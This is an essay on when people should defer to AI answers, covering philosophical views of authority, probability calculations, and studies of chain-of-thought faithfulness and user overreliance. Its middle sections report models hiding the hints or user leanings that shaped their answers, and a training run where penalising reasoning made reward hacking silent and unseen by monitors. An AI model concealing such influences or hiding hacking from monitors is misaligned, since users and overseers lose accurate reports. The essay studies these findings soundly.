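1. If a layperson adds evidence that the expert has already considered to the expert's judgment, her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's.
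2. If it differs for that reason, it is most likely irrational, because the expert evaluated the same evidence better.
3. So adding that evidence will most likely make her conclusion irrational.

For example, if an expert is 78% confident and a layperson adds her own doubts, she ends up below 78%, even though the expert already took those doubts into account. Grundmann limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relies on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer.

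The restriction also gives laypeople some ways to reject outrageous claims, such as using the opinions of other experts, spotting a contradiction, or drawing on another discipline, as when physics counts against a forecast of raining potatoes. Grundmann even allows agreement among laypeople to outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. His example is 1,000 people who independently reach the same answer to a calculation, though 55 people agreeing would be enough if each is right 51% of the time.

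Grundmann thinks people shouldn't reject claims merely because they sound absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another with nothing behind it. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people keep their first choice. Someone who rejected whatever sounded absurd would reject the correct answer.

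But Grundmann's view still has a consequence that is hard to accept. If a doctor in an isolated community prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and the patient can't learn what other doctors think, Grundmann accepts that it may be rational to believe the doctor. The total evidence view avoids this because the patient must weigh the doctor's general reliability against how unlikely this particular claim was to begin with. If she starts at 10,000 to 1 against the prescription being sound, and the doctor's word counts 19 to 1 in its favour, she should still put the odds at more than 500 to 1 against.

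### Lange on deferring to AI

Lange considers what follows if some AI systems are authorities. He rejects AI preemptionism, the view that a user should treat the output of a recognised artificial authority in its domain as a reason that replaces her independent reasons for or against the claim. He thinks AI makes three familiar objections to this view stronger. The view is still tempting for a narrow system that makes fewer errors than human experts and doesn't get tired.

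Lange's best point seems to be that an authority may have overlooked something the user knows, such as the patient's kidney disease, and that an AI's good record makes the user less likely to suspect an oversight.

A corrupt community can also be harder to escape when AI systems select what its members see, because people may not notice what an algorithm has left out, while they sometimes do notice a leader's biases or inconsistencies. This worry is serious for a recommendation feed but much less so for a classifier that only reads X-rays.

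Lange's remaining point is that users who defer to an opaque system can give up reasons of their own. A doctor who drops her own diagnostic reasoning in favour of the system's verdict, for example, loses one basis for her belief without gaining another that she can examine. Chatbots usually offer reasons, so for them the worry depends on whether those reasons are good.

In place of preemption, Lange proposes that an AI's output should contribute to the user's reasons. The rule he gives for doing this is more specific. A user withholds or revisits deference if any of the following holds:

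- **Domain mismatch:** the claim lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
- **Signs of unreliability:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **A conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. Lange thinks few current systems easily qualify as authorities, since they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and some way for users to tell whether these conditions are met. Narrow medical imaging systems come close when they have undergone rigorous clinical validation.

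In practice, this is very similar to restricted preemption. Constantin and Grundmann give authorities special standing only within their field, and evidence of unreliability would undermine it. They also think a layperson should suspend judgment when equally good authorities conflict. They let her use evidence she has reason to think the authority ignored, which is nearly the same as Lange's condition about novel evidence. If none of the four conditions holds, both views lead the patient to accept the chatbot's answer despite the magazine article.

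Restricted preemption and Lange's rule may give different results once a condition does hold. Suppose the patient realises that she never mentioned her kidney disease. Under restricted preemption, the disease counts as evidence but the article still doesn't, because the chatbot has probably dealt with claims like the article's. Under Lange's rule, she reconsiders whether to defer at all, so the article might count again. Either way, she can usually supply the missing fact and ask again, as Lange suggests.

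Lange's account also differs from restricted preemption in how confident it implies the user should be. If her own reasons really contribute, they should change her confidence even when she accepts the AI's answer. His rule doesn't cover this because it specifies only whether to defer.

### Working out how much the user's view should count

Suppose a user is right 70% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question, and an AI is right 95% of the time. Before either has looked at a question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Assume too that each is equally accurate whichever answer is true and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the average results would be:

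| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 665 | 285 |
| **AI wrong** | 35 | 15 |

The AI and the user disagree on 320 questions, and the AI is right on 285 of those, or about 89%. The odds give the same result. Dividing the AI's odds of being right, 19 to 1, by the user's, 7 to 3, gives odds of about 8 to 1 in the AI's favour when they disagree. They agree on 680 questions and are right on 665 of those, or about 98%.

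A user who weighs both views therefore accepts the AI's answer every time, just as one who preempts does. Each gets 950 questions right, so the track-record argument gives no reason to prefer either policy here. But the user who preempts is 95% confident in every answer, which is too low when her own view agrees with the AI's and too high when it doesn't. If an action is safe only when she is at least 90% sure, weighing would lead her to look further before acting on an answer she disagrees with, while preempting would lead her to act without looking further.

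Dormandy's proposal also leads to overconfidence in this sort of case. Someone who let agreement raise her confidence to 98% but ignored disagreement would be about 97% confident on average but right only 95% of the time. If her own reasons are independent enough to count when they support the AI's answer, they should also count when they oppose it.

To reverse the AI's verdict, the contrary evidence has to favour the other answer by more than 19 to 1. If each person is right 70% of the time, three who independently reached the other answer would favour it by about 13 to 1, and four by about 30 to 1, so it would take four. A pharmacist who was right 97% of the time could reverse the verdict alone, but the pharmacist's answer would then be only about 63% likely to be correct, so it makes more sense to investigate further than to accept either answer.

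The user could overrule the AI only when she feels certain. Lackey has suggested something like this, but Hexsel objects, following Grundmann, that laypeople are often certain of falsehoods. Suppose the user feels certain on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and that the AI would get 95 of them right. By overruling it, she gains four correct answers if she is right on 99, but loses 15 if she is right on only 80. She could never gain more than five, so the better the AI is, the stronger her evidence must be that she is likely to be right when she feels certain.

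The calculation changes if the AI has already used the user's evidence. Suppose her opinion comes entirely from a website that the AI has also evaluated, so that the AI remains 95% likely to be right whether or not she agrees. They would then disagree on about 278 questions instead of 320, and the AI would be right on about 264 of those, or 95%. Lowering her confidence in the AI's answer to 89% would be the double counting that worries Grundmann. The total evidence view doesn't require this, because evidence that adds nothing to the AI's verdict should receive no further weight.

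For ordinary factual questions, the philosophical dispute depends largely on a factual question, which is how much of the user's evidence the AI has already evaluated properly. Her opinion about what a website meant probably adds little, but an allergy she hasn't mentioned may be enough to reverse the answer. Lackey's earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* similarly concludes that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

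### Moral questions

A man asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move his frail father into a care home against his father's wishes. It replies that the move would be permissible, and he believes it. If his sister asks why he thinks so, "the chatbot told me" is a poor answer, though it would be a fine answer if she asked how he knew the home's visiting hours.

Many philosophers think he lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why the move would be right or wrong. Zagzebski agrees that nobody can get this understanding from testimony alone, though other people can help. But she holds that an authority can justify a moral belief in the same way as any other belief. On her view, the man could be justified in believing that the move is permissible without being able to tell whether it would still be permissible if his father's health improved.

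There is also a good argument *for* deferring on moral questions. If the man is exhausted and wants his father's house, his own reflection may be badly biased. Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, points out that more deliberation gives such a person more chances to rationalise good advice away. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. She would probably do better to defer to the colleague than to weigh the colleague's judgment against her own. But this argument supports deferring to a chatbot only if its answers aren't biased towards what the user wants to hear, and training that rewards pleasing replies could bias them that way.

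The larger difficulty is establishing that any person or system is right about morality 95% of the time. Sarah McGrath argues, in a passage that Lackey also quotes, that people identify experts most easily when they have an independent and uncontroversial check on who is getting things right. An eclipse provides such a check on astronomers, but there is no equivalent for moral experts. A benchmark of disputed moral questions would need an answer key, and a high score would show mainly that the AI agreed with whoever wrote the key. Without a better measure of accuracy, the calculation used for factual questions can't be applied to moral ones.

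Grundmann considers the worry that deference would harm moral inquiry. If either Bernard Williams or Philippa Foot had been slightly more reliable about moral philosophy, and the other had simply deferred, their debate would have ended and philosophy would have been worse for it. Grundmann replies that a belief can be rational even if holding it is bad for inquiry, and that two such philosophers would each have insights and arguments the other hadn't fully considered. This answers the worry about Williams and Foot, but people who all defer to the same chatbot may never develop arguments of their own.

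Some questions that seem to call for expertise also depend on the person's values. Popowicz gives the example of a patient who must choose between a longer life and a shorter one of better quality. A doctor may know much more about the likely results of each treatment, but the patient has evidence about her own preferences that the doctor lacks. Under Lange's condition about novel evidence, she should not defer to an AI on the whole decision, even if it predicts survival very accurately.

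Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers rather than authorities. This suits moral questions well, because people who disagree about an answer often agree about which considerations matter. In the debate over abortion, for example, Lackey notes that most people agree that the mother's rights matter, as do whether a fetus is a person and what people owe to those who depend on them. The man could ask the chatbot what he may have overlooked, such as whether home care would meet his father's needs or how well his father understands the risks of staying. He would still have to decide how much his father's wishes should count against his own exhaustion.

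## What the reasons an AI gives can and cannot show

The man deciding about his father can use the chatbot's list of considerations because he can judge each one himself. On factual questions, too, a chatbot can give users material to judge besides its verdict. Some of this material supports the verdict directly, some only shows users where to look, and some is about the chatbot rather than the subject.

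### Five things a system can offer

The patient has given up ibuprofen because of her kidneys and now takes only paracetamol. The packet allows up to 4 grams in any 24 hours. She plans to take 1 gram at 7 a.m., noon, 5 p.m. and 10 p.m. every day, and asks her chatbot whether the plan stays within that limit.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a plan's total is within a limit, and it answers only "yes". Her only reason to believe the answer is what she knows about the chatbot's accuracy on similar questions. She can't tell a wrong "yes" from a right one by reading it, so to learn how common the wrong ones are, she would have to ask about plans whose totals she already knows, including some that exceed the limit.

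The chatbot could add the argument that the doses fall at the same times every day, so any 24 hours contain four 1-gram doses, or 4 grams, which the packet allows. This argument supports the claim no matter who wrote it, and the patient can check it without knowing anything about the chatbot. But an argument fails if a premise is false or a step doesn't follow. Suppose she changes her plan and takes doses at 10 a.m., 2 p.m., 6 p.m. and 10 p.m. on Monday, then at 6 a.m., 10 a.m., 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. on Tuesday. The chatbot might argue that she stays within the limit because she takes 4 grams on each day. But by 6 a.m. on Tuesday she has taken 5 grams in 20 hours. She can find the error by checking whether any 24-hour period contains more than 4 grams.

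A citation, such as a link to the manufacturer's leaflet, supports one premise of the argument, the 4-gram limit, by directing the patient to somebody who has grounds for it. The leaflet may not exist, or it may give a different limit or describe a children's product. The patient can check by opening the link and looking for the passage.

The chatbot might also explain how it reached the answer, such as "I counted the doses in every 24-hour period." That is a claim about the chatbot, and it supports the answer only indirectly, by indicating that a sound method produced it. If something else produced the answer, that support is lost. The patient can't watch the computation, but she can test the claim by changing a detail that shouldn't affect a count. If she adds that her sister, a nurse, thinks the plan breaks the limit, and the answer changes to "no" although the dose times are the same,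 the chatbot wasn't simply counting.

Finally, the system could supply a certificate that a machine can check. Here it might be a list of dose times, which a short program reads to add up the doses in every 24-hour period. If the program is correct, the sum no longer depends on the chatbot's reliability. Machine-checked mathematical proofs have the same advantage. But the program may not check what the patient wants to know. If she also takes a cold remedy that contains paracetamol and left it off the list, she can be over the limit even though the certificate is valid. Running the program again won't reveal the omission, so she has to compare the list with what she actually takes.

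### An argument is not a report

A chatbot can express an argument for its answer and an account of how it reached that answer in nearly the same words, so the two are easy to confuse. "Any 24 hours contain four doses" is about the plan, while "I counted four doses" is about the chatbot. The argument offers a justificatory reason, which is a reason to believe the claim. The account offers an explanatory reason, which is what led the chatbot to its answer, and the account is faithful if it describes this correctly.

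If the patient had mentioned that her sister approves of the plan, the chatbot might have based its answer on a count or on the sister's opinion. What it writes may or may not show which one it used.

| | Sound argument | Bad argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | It counted the doses in every 24 hours, and reports that | It counted the doses in each calendar day, and reports that |
| **Unfaithful** | It followed the sister's opinion, but presents a count for every 24 hours | It followed the sister's opinion, but presents a count for each calendar day |

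In the bottom left cell, the patient has a false belief about the chatbot but an excellent reason to believe her plan is within the limit. In the top right cell, she has an accurate report of a bad method, which lets her see the mistake.

Researchers who measure faithfulness make the same distinction. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of tests, counts reasoning with a wrong intermediate conclusion as faithful if it accurately shows how the model reached its answer. It uses the term "post-hoc rationalization" only for cases where the model reaches an answer first and then builds reasoning to fit it. *ReFIne* (2025) also separates faithfulness from readability, since a clear, well-organised explanation can still leave out what led the model to its answer.

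A patient needs a faithful report of how the chatbot reached its answer only when she can't check the argument herself, or when she wants to know how far to trust the next answer. A chatbot that based its answer on her sister's opinion this time will probably be wrong when her sister is. The parent in the dog-or-wolf case was in the same position, and a faithful report that the classifier had found no snow would have helped more than any argument about muzzles and legs.

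### Reasoning text and the summaries that replace it

Many language models now write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they give an answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it lets the model do more computation and can change the answer, often making it more accurate. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers compares it to a person thinking out loud, which often but not always gives some insight into how that person is reasoning.

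The reasoning a model writes out may not show how it reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that developers train these models on whether the answer is right, and that nothing in this objective requires the text to describe the computation accurately. A model can therefore reach its answer by a different route from the one it describes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal states and found that some settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning.

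Most users never see the full text of a model's reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a smaller model may write the summary, or users may see only brief labels such as "planning" or "evaluating".

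This means that an influence on the answer can be left out at two stages. If the reasoning text mentions it 80% of the time, and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the user learns of it 40% of the time. A good score for the full text therefore does not guarantee that the summary on the patient's phone will mention the influence.

### Planting a hint and looking for a mention of it

No readable record of a model's whole computation exists, so researchers can't check its reasoning text against one. Instead, they usually plant something in the question that shouldn't affect the answer, then see whether the answer changes and whether the text mentions the cause. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they attributed a suggested answer to a supposed expert, or arranged example questions so that the position of the right answer followed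 a pattern. The models' answers shifted toward the suggestion or the pattern, and their explanations didn't mention either influence.

The models Turpin tested predate the current kind, which developers train to reason at length. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of these newer models by including six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of candour. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

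Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions with and without the hints, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did.

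The difference between those rates matters a great deal to someone reading the text for signs of trouble. Suppose hints change 30% of answers, and the text never mentions a hint that had no effect. If the text mentions 25% of the influential hints, finding no mention should lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a hint changed the answer only from 30% to about 24%. If it mentions 90% of them, the estimate should fall to about 4%.

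A single rate for each model is still misleading, because the rate depends heavily on the hint. Across the models Young tested, the text acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is hard too. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on the user-opinion hints, agreement between classifiers was in places barely better than chance. In Young's most striking comparison, keywords connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. That may be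 too strong, since a short answer omits most of the reasoning before it, and a keyword can appear without any acknowledgement that the hint made a difference. But whatever explains the gap, a user who reads only the answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

### Influences that come from somewhere else

In these tests the hint is usually in the question, where the user could notice it. A chatbot that can search someone's email or files may pick up influences the user has forgotten. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models with 5,000 prompts that revealed a user's leanings. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's politics were either summarized plainly or had to be inferred from raw material such as emails.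 The same material appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool the model had apparently called.

The researchers counted an answer as silently tailored if it followed the user's leaning and the reasoning text recorded no decision to do so:

share silently tailored = share that follow the leaning × (1 − share of those whose text records the decision)

Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the leaning, depending on how it reached the model. If half of answers follow it, and the text records the decision in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers are tailored with no record of it in the text. If the text records the decision in only 10% of those cases, the share rises to 45% of all answers.

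All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the leaning, and also when it came through a tool. The drop with tools ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another, and telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably eliminate it. If the patient's chatbot reads an email in which she tells a friend that she can't face another doctor's appointment, it may lean towards reassuring her. It is less likely to record this in its reasoning than if she had typed it into the chat.

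An answer can also match someone's leaning by coincidence. To limit this, Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue. Another language model did the grading. With a second grader, disclosure rates were higher for every model but the pattern was the same, so the direction of the gaps is better established than their size. These results and Young's don't cover the leading commercial models, whose full reasoning outsiders generally can't read.

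### Changing the text itself

Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time, presented single sentences alone, and shuffled the sentences. If a model works through a sequence of steps, removing one should often change the answer, and one alone should seldom be enough to produce it. The paper concludes that most of the leading models it tested produce "decorative" reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on school mathematics, where it scored 54% on the removal test.

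This test can miss the effect of redundant reasoning. If the patient's chatbot adds up her doses twice, deleting either sum won't change the answer, though both might have contributed to it. The evidence is clearer when deleting a sentence does change the answer, because this shows that the answer depended at least partly on the text.

Even when a model's hidden reasoning text shapes its answer, the explanation shown to the user may be unfaithful and leave that reasoning out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into the hidden text, for example that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The inserted reasons shaped the answers, but the models did not disclose them.

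### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from evidence of this kind that reasoning text is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava) objects that the hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, and any account in ordinary sentences must omit nearly all of them. On questions that required several steps, many of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints more often when given more room to write, with the rate reaching 90% in some settings.

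They are right that an omission is different from a falsehood. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since *ReFIne*, for example, requires a faithful text to state everything that influenced the solution. How much an omission matters to the patient depends on which influence is missing. She loses nothing if the text leaves out how the model converted "noon" to 12:00. But if it accurately describes a count and omits that her sister's opinion settled the answer, she misses the one detail that would have made her check.

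### When training penalises the reasoning

Penalising bad reasoning wherever it appears in a model's text can go wrong. Google has reported a case in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached a model's written reasoning during training. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

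Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results from a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

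If the 26% rise means that the model took 126 shortcuts for every 100 it had taken before, then silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty had suppressed them. It was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models, but the mechanism is simple. Training that penalizes a model for mentioning its hacking can remove the mentions without stopping the hacking.

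The result also affects how to interpret later faithfulness scores. Reasoning text that shows no misconduct is weaker evidence of good conduct if the developer trained the model to make that text look clean, and users usually cannot tell whether that happened.

### Whether users should see the reasons at all

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that developers should stop showing users these reasons. Its case is roughly this:

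1. Reasoning text invites users to treat the system as something that understands the subject.
2. The text isn't a dependable account of what produced the answer, and the summaries that users see are less dependable still.
3. Even a faithful account can explain a wrong answer, and explanations have not been shown to make users reject wrong answers.
4. What justifies relying on a system is evidence of how well it performs in use.
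5. So the practice of asking models for user-facing reasons does more to persuade than to inform, and developers should discourage it.

The fourth step borrows from the philosopher Alex London, who compares AI tools to drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Clinical studies can justify relying on such a tool, as they do for paracetamol, but a paragraph of fluent reasoning can't replace them. The paper also describes clinicians who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and responded, "the model must know something I don't". Their response is disturbing because the contradiction was a defeater, and they took it as a sign of superior knowledge.

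The third step is the most open to challenge. How explanations affect people has to be tested by experiment, and Palod and colleagues found that one format, with arguments both for and against an answer, did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Another reply grants the first two steps but holds that an argument's origin doesn't matter if the reader can check it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) allows for this view by distinguishing a trace of the mechanism from a justification, which consists of "reasons that, if true, make the answer make sense". When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, they get a justification. The paper adds that people can't report what their neurons did either, and nobody refuses to hear a colleague's argument for that reason.

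The reply works well for the dose plan. If the chatbot gives its argument, the patient can work through it on paper and find the mistake, which is that it counted by calendar day. She would have no chance of noticing this from the conclusion alone, so withholding the argument for fear of misleading her would leave her worse off.

Judging an AI's answer by the reasons it gives works badly when the user can't check the premises. Suppose a chatbot tells her that a certain painkiller is safe for her kidneys and adds three sentences about blood flow and enzymes. Language models can write such sentences for wrong answers almost as easily as for right ones. If a plausible argument accompanies 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, getting one should multiply her odds that the answer is right by only about 1.06, though it will probably reassure her much more than that justifies.

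A complete ban seems too strong, especially outside medicine, where nobody is likely to run a clinical study of most questions people ask. A more defensible policy would present the text as an argument for the answer and drop words such as "thinking", which encourage users to read it as a report of how the system reached it. This would resolve the paper's second objection and part of its first. But a patient who cannot check the argument's claim about enzymes would still need another source for it.

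### Citations

A citation is meant to provide that, and it has an advantage over reasoning text because the patient doesn't need to know whether the chatbot used the leaflet. Even if the chatbot produced the 4-gram figure first and found the leaflet afterwards, the premise is supported if the leaflet gives that limit for people like her.

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of how well assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant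 problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

These results are for the assistants of mid-2025, and later versions may do better or worse. The 31% combines several failures, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. An invented source is the best-known failure and the easiest to catch, because searching for the title or clicking the link will usually expose it. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because the link works, the outlet is respectable and the headline is on the right subject.

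Suppose that out of 100 citations, 3 refer to sources that don't exist and 17 refer to real sources that don't support the claim. A reader who only checks that each source exists will discard the 3, but 17 of the remaining 97, or nearly 18%, will still be bad, even though she might reasonably feel that she has checked them all.

A mismatch can arise even when the model has been given the right document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that summarise a given text and found that they sometimes depart from it without saying so. It attributes this to alignment training, which developers use to make models behave as intended. The paper sorted 5,640 samples of the models' reasoning by how they related to the task, and one category is reasoning that complies with the task followed by a summary that doesn't. So even if the patient could read the model's full reasoning and saw it commit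 to reporting the leaflet accurately, she would still have to check the line about the daily limit in the leaflet itself.

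## How people respond to AI answers and arguments

The patient can catch a wrong daily limit by checking the manufacturer's leaflet, but she has to decide to check it. Psychologists study decisions like this by giving people an AI system that is sometimes wrong, without telling them when, and recording which answers they accept.

### Right and wrong answers from the same chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

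In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked or ignore it. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. Participants typed in their own final answers.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could use a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Accuracy was therefore 25 percentage points higher with a correct chatbot than without one, and 14 points lower with an incorrect one (15 in the paper's summary). Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

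The 79.8% figure excludes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. With those included, people consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles it would have got wrong. Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first. Access to the chatbot added only about 14 errors per 100 of these puzzles, so by a rough estimate people would have got two thirds of those 42 in 100 wrong without it.

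The other third is still a real harm, and participants didn't seem to notice it. Their average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. The distinction is reasonable, but the experiments recorded only what people answered and whether they had opened the chat, not how carefully they thought. Someone who studied the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing would count as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading the rationale.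 So there is much better evidence that people follow wrong answers than that they stop thinking.

A second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Under that limit, people working alone solved 32.6% of the puzzles, while regular chatbot users solved 71.3% of those the chatbot got right and 12.1% of those it got wrong. Participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so regular users may have differed from the others in other ways, but correct answers clearly helped people who were short of time.

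### Paying people to be right

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither money nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were more selective rather than more suspicious of everything.

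| Share of puzzles solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| When the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| When the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved accuracy in every row. But when the chatbot was wrong, the motivated group scored about 19 points lower than when working alone, while the other group scored only about 12 points lower. People who were trying harder could solve more puzzles themselves, so following bad advice could reduce their accuracy more. The figures for working alone are the least precise, because each participant did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

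Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them helped. This matters in practice because an employer can reward accuracy, but hardly anyone can give immediate feedback, such as the right answer seconds after a patient asks about ibuprofen.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured whether people were willing to leave a question unanswered, which the puzzle experiments didn't do. This was the main outcome of their five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom describe in writing, because models trained largely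 on text tend to get them wrong. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost never got one right.

In one experiment with 310 people, participants without AI suspended judgment on 44% of the questions, while those who could ask an AI suspended judgment on only 3%. In another experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Across experiments, people without AI suspended judgment on 17% to 44% of questions, but people with AI never did so on more than 6% when no money was at stake.

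Across the groups that had no money at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI only 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up a correct answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have declined whenever they thought they were more likely to be wrong than right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people without AI answered 33% of the questions correctly and declined 21%, which works out at an average loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. People with AI answered 17% correctly and declined 2%, and lost about 38 cents.

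The stakes had more effect when the researchers repeated them before every question. People with AI then asked for advice less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and suspended judgment on 8% of questions instead of 2%. That was still far below the 41% among people who had the same stakes but no AI. Apparently some participants had doubts about the AI that they acted on only when a mistake had consequences for them.

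In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results. When nothing was at stake, suspended judgments fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. That doesn't seem to follow, since the participants didn't know it was usually wrong or which model it was, and they got no feedback. People can have a good reason to trust a source that turns out to be bad. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone who expected the unnamed AI to be about as good as those models could reasonably have been 76% confident in its answers.

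The experiments establish that people were ready to believe a single answer from an unidentified system on a subject where they would otherwise often have admitted ignorance. Whether that readiness is a fault depends on how often such systems are right, and these experiments were deliberately designed so that the system was almost never right.

### Explanations that help people spot errors

Adding an explanation to an AI's answer might help people by giving them something to check, or mislead them by making a wrong answer more convincing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is whether it seems coherent to people, from its utility, which is whether it helps them reach a goal such as making accurate decisions.

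Palod and colleagues tested utility for people who probably couldn't work out the answers themselves. They gave high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment.

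The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

The most important number for overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. It follows from the paper's accuracy figures, because half of the answers were right and half were wrong:

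wrong answers accepted = 100% + right answers accepted − 2 × judgments that were correct

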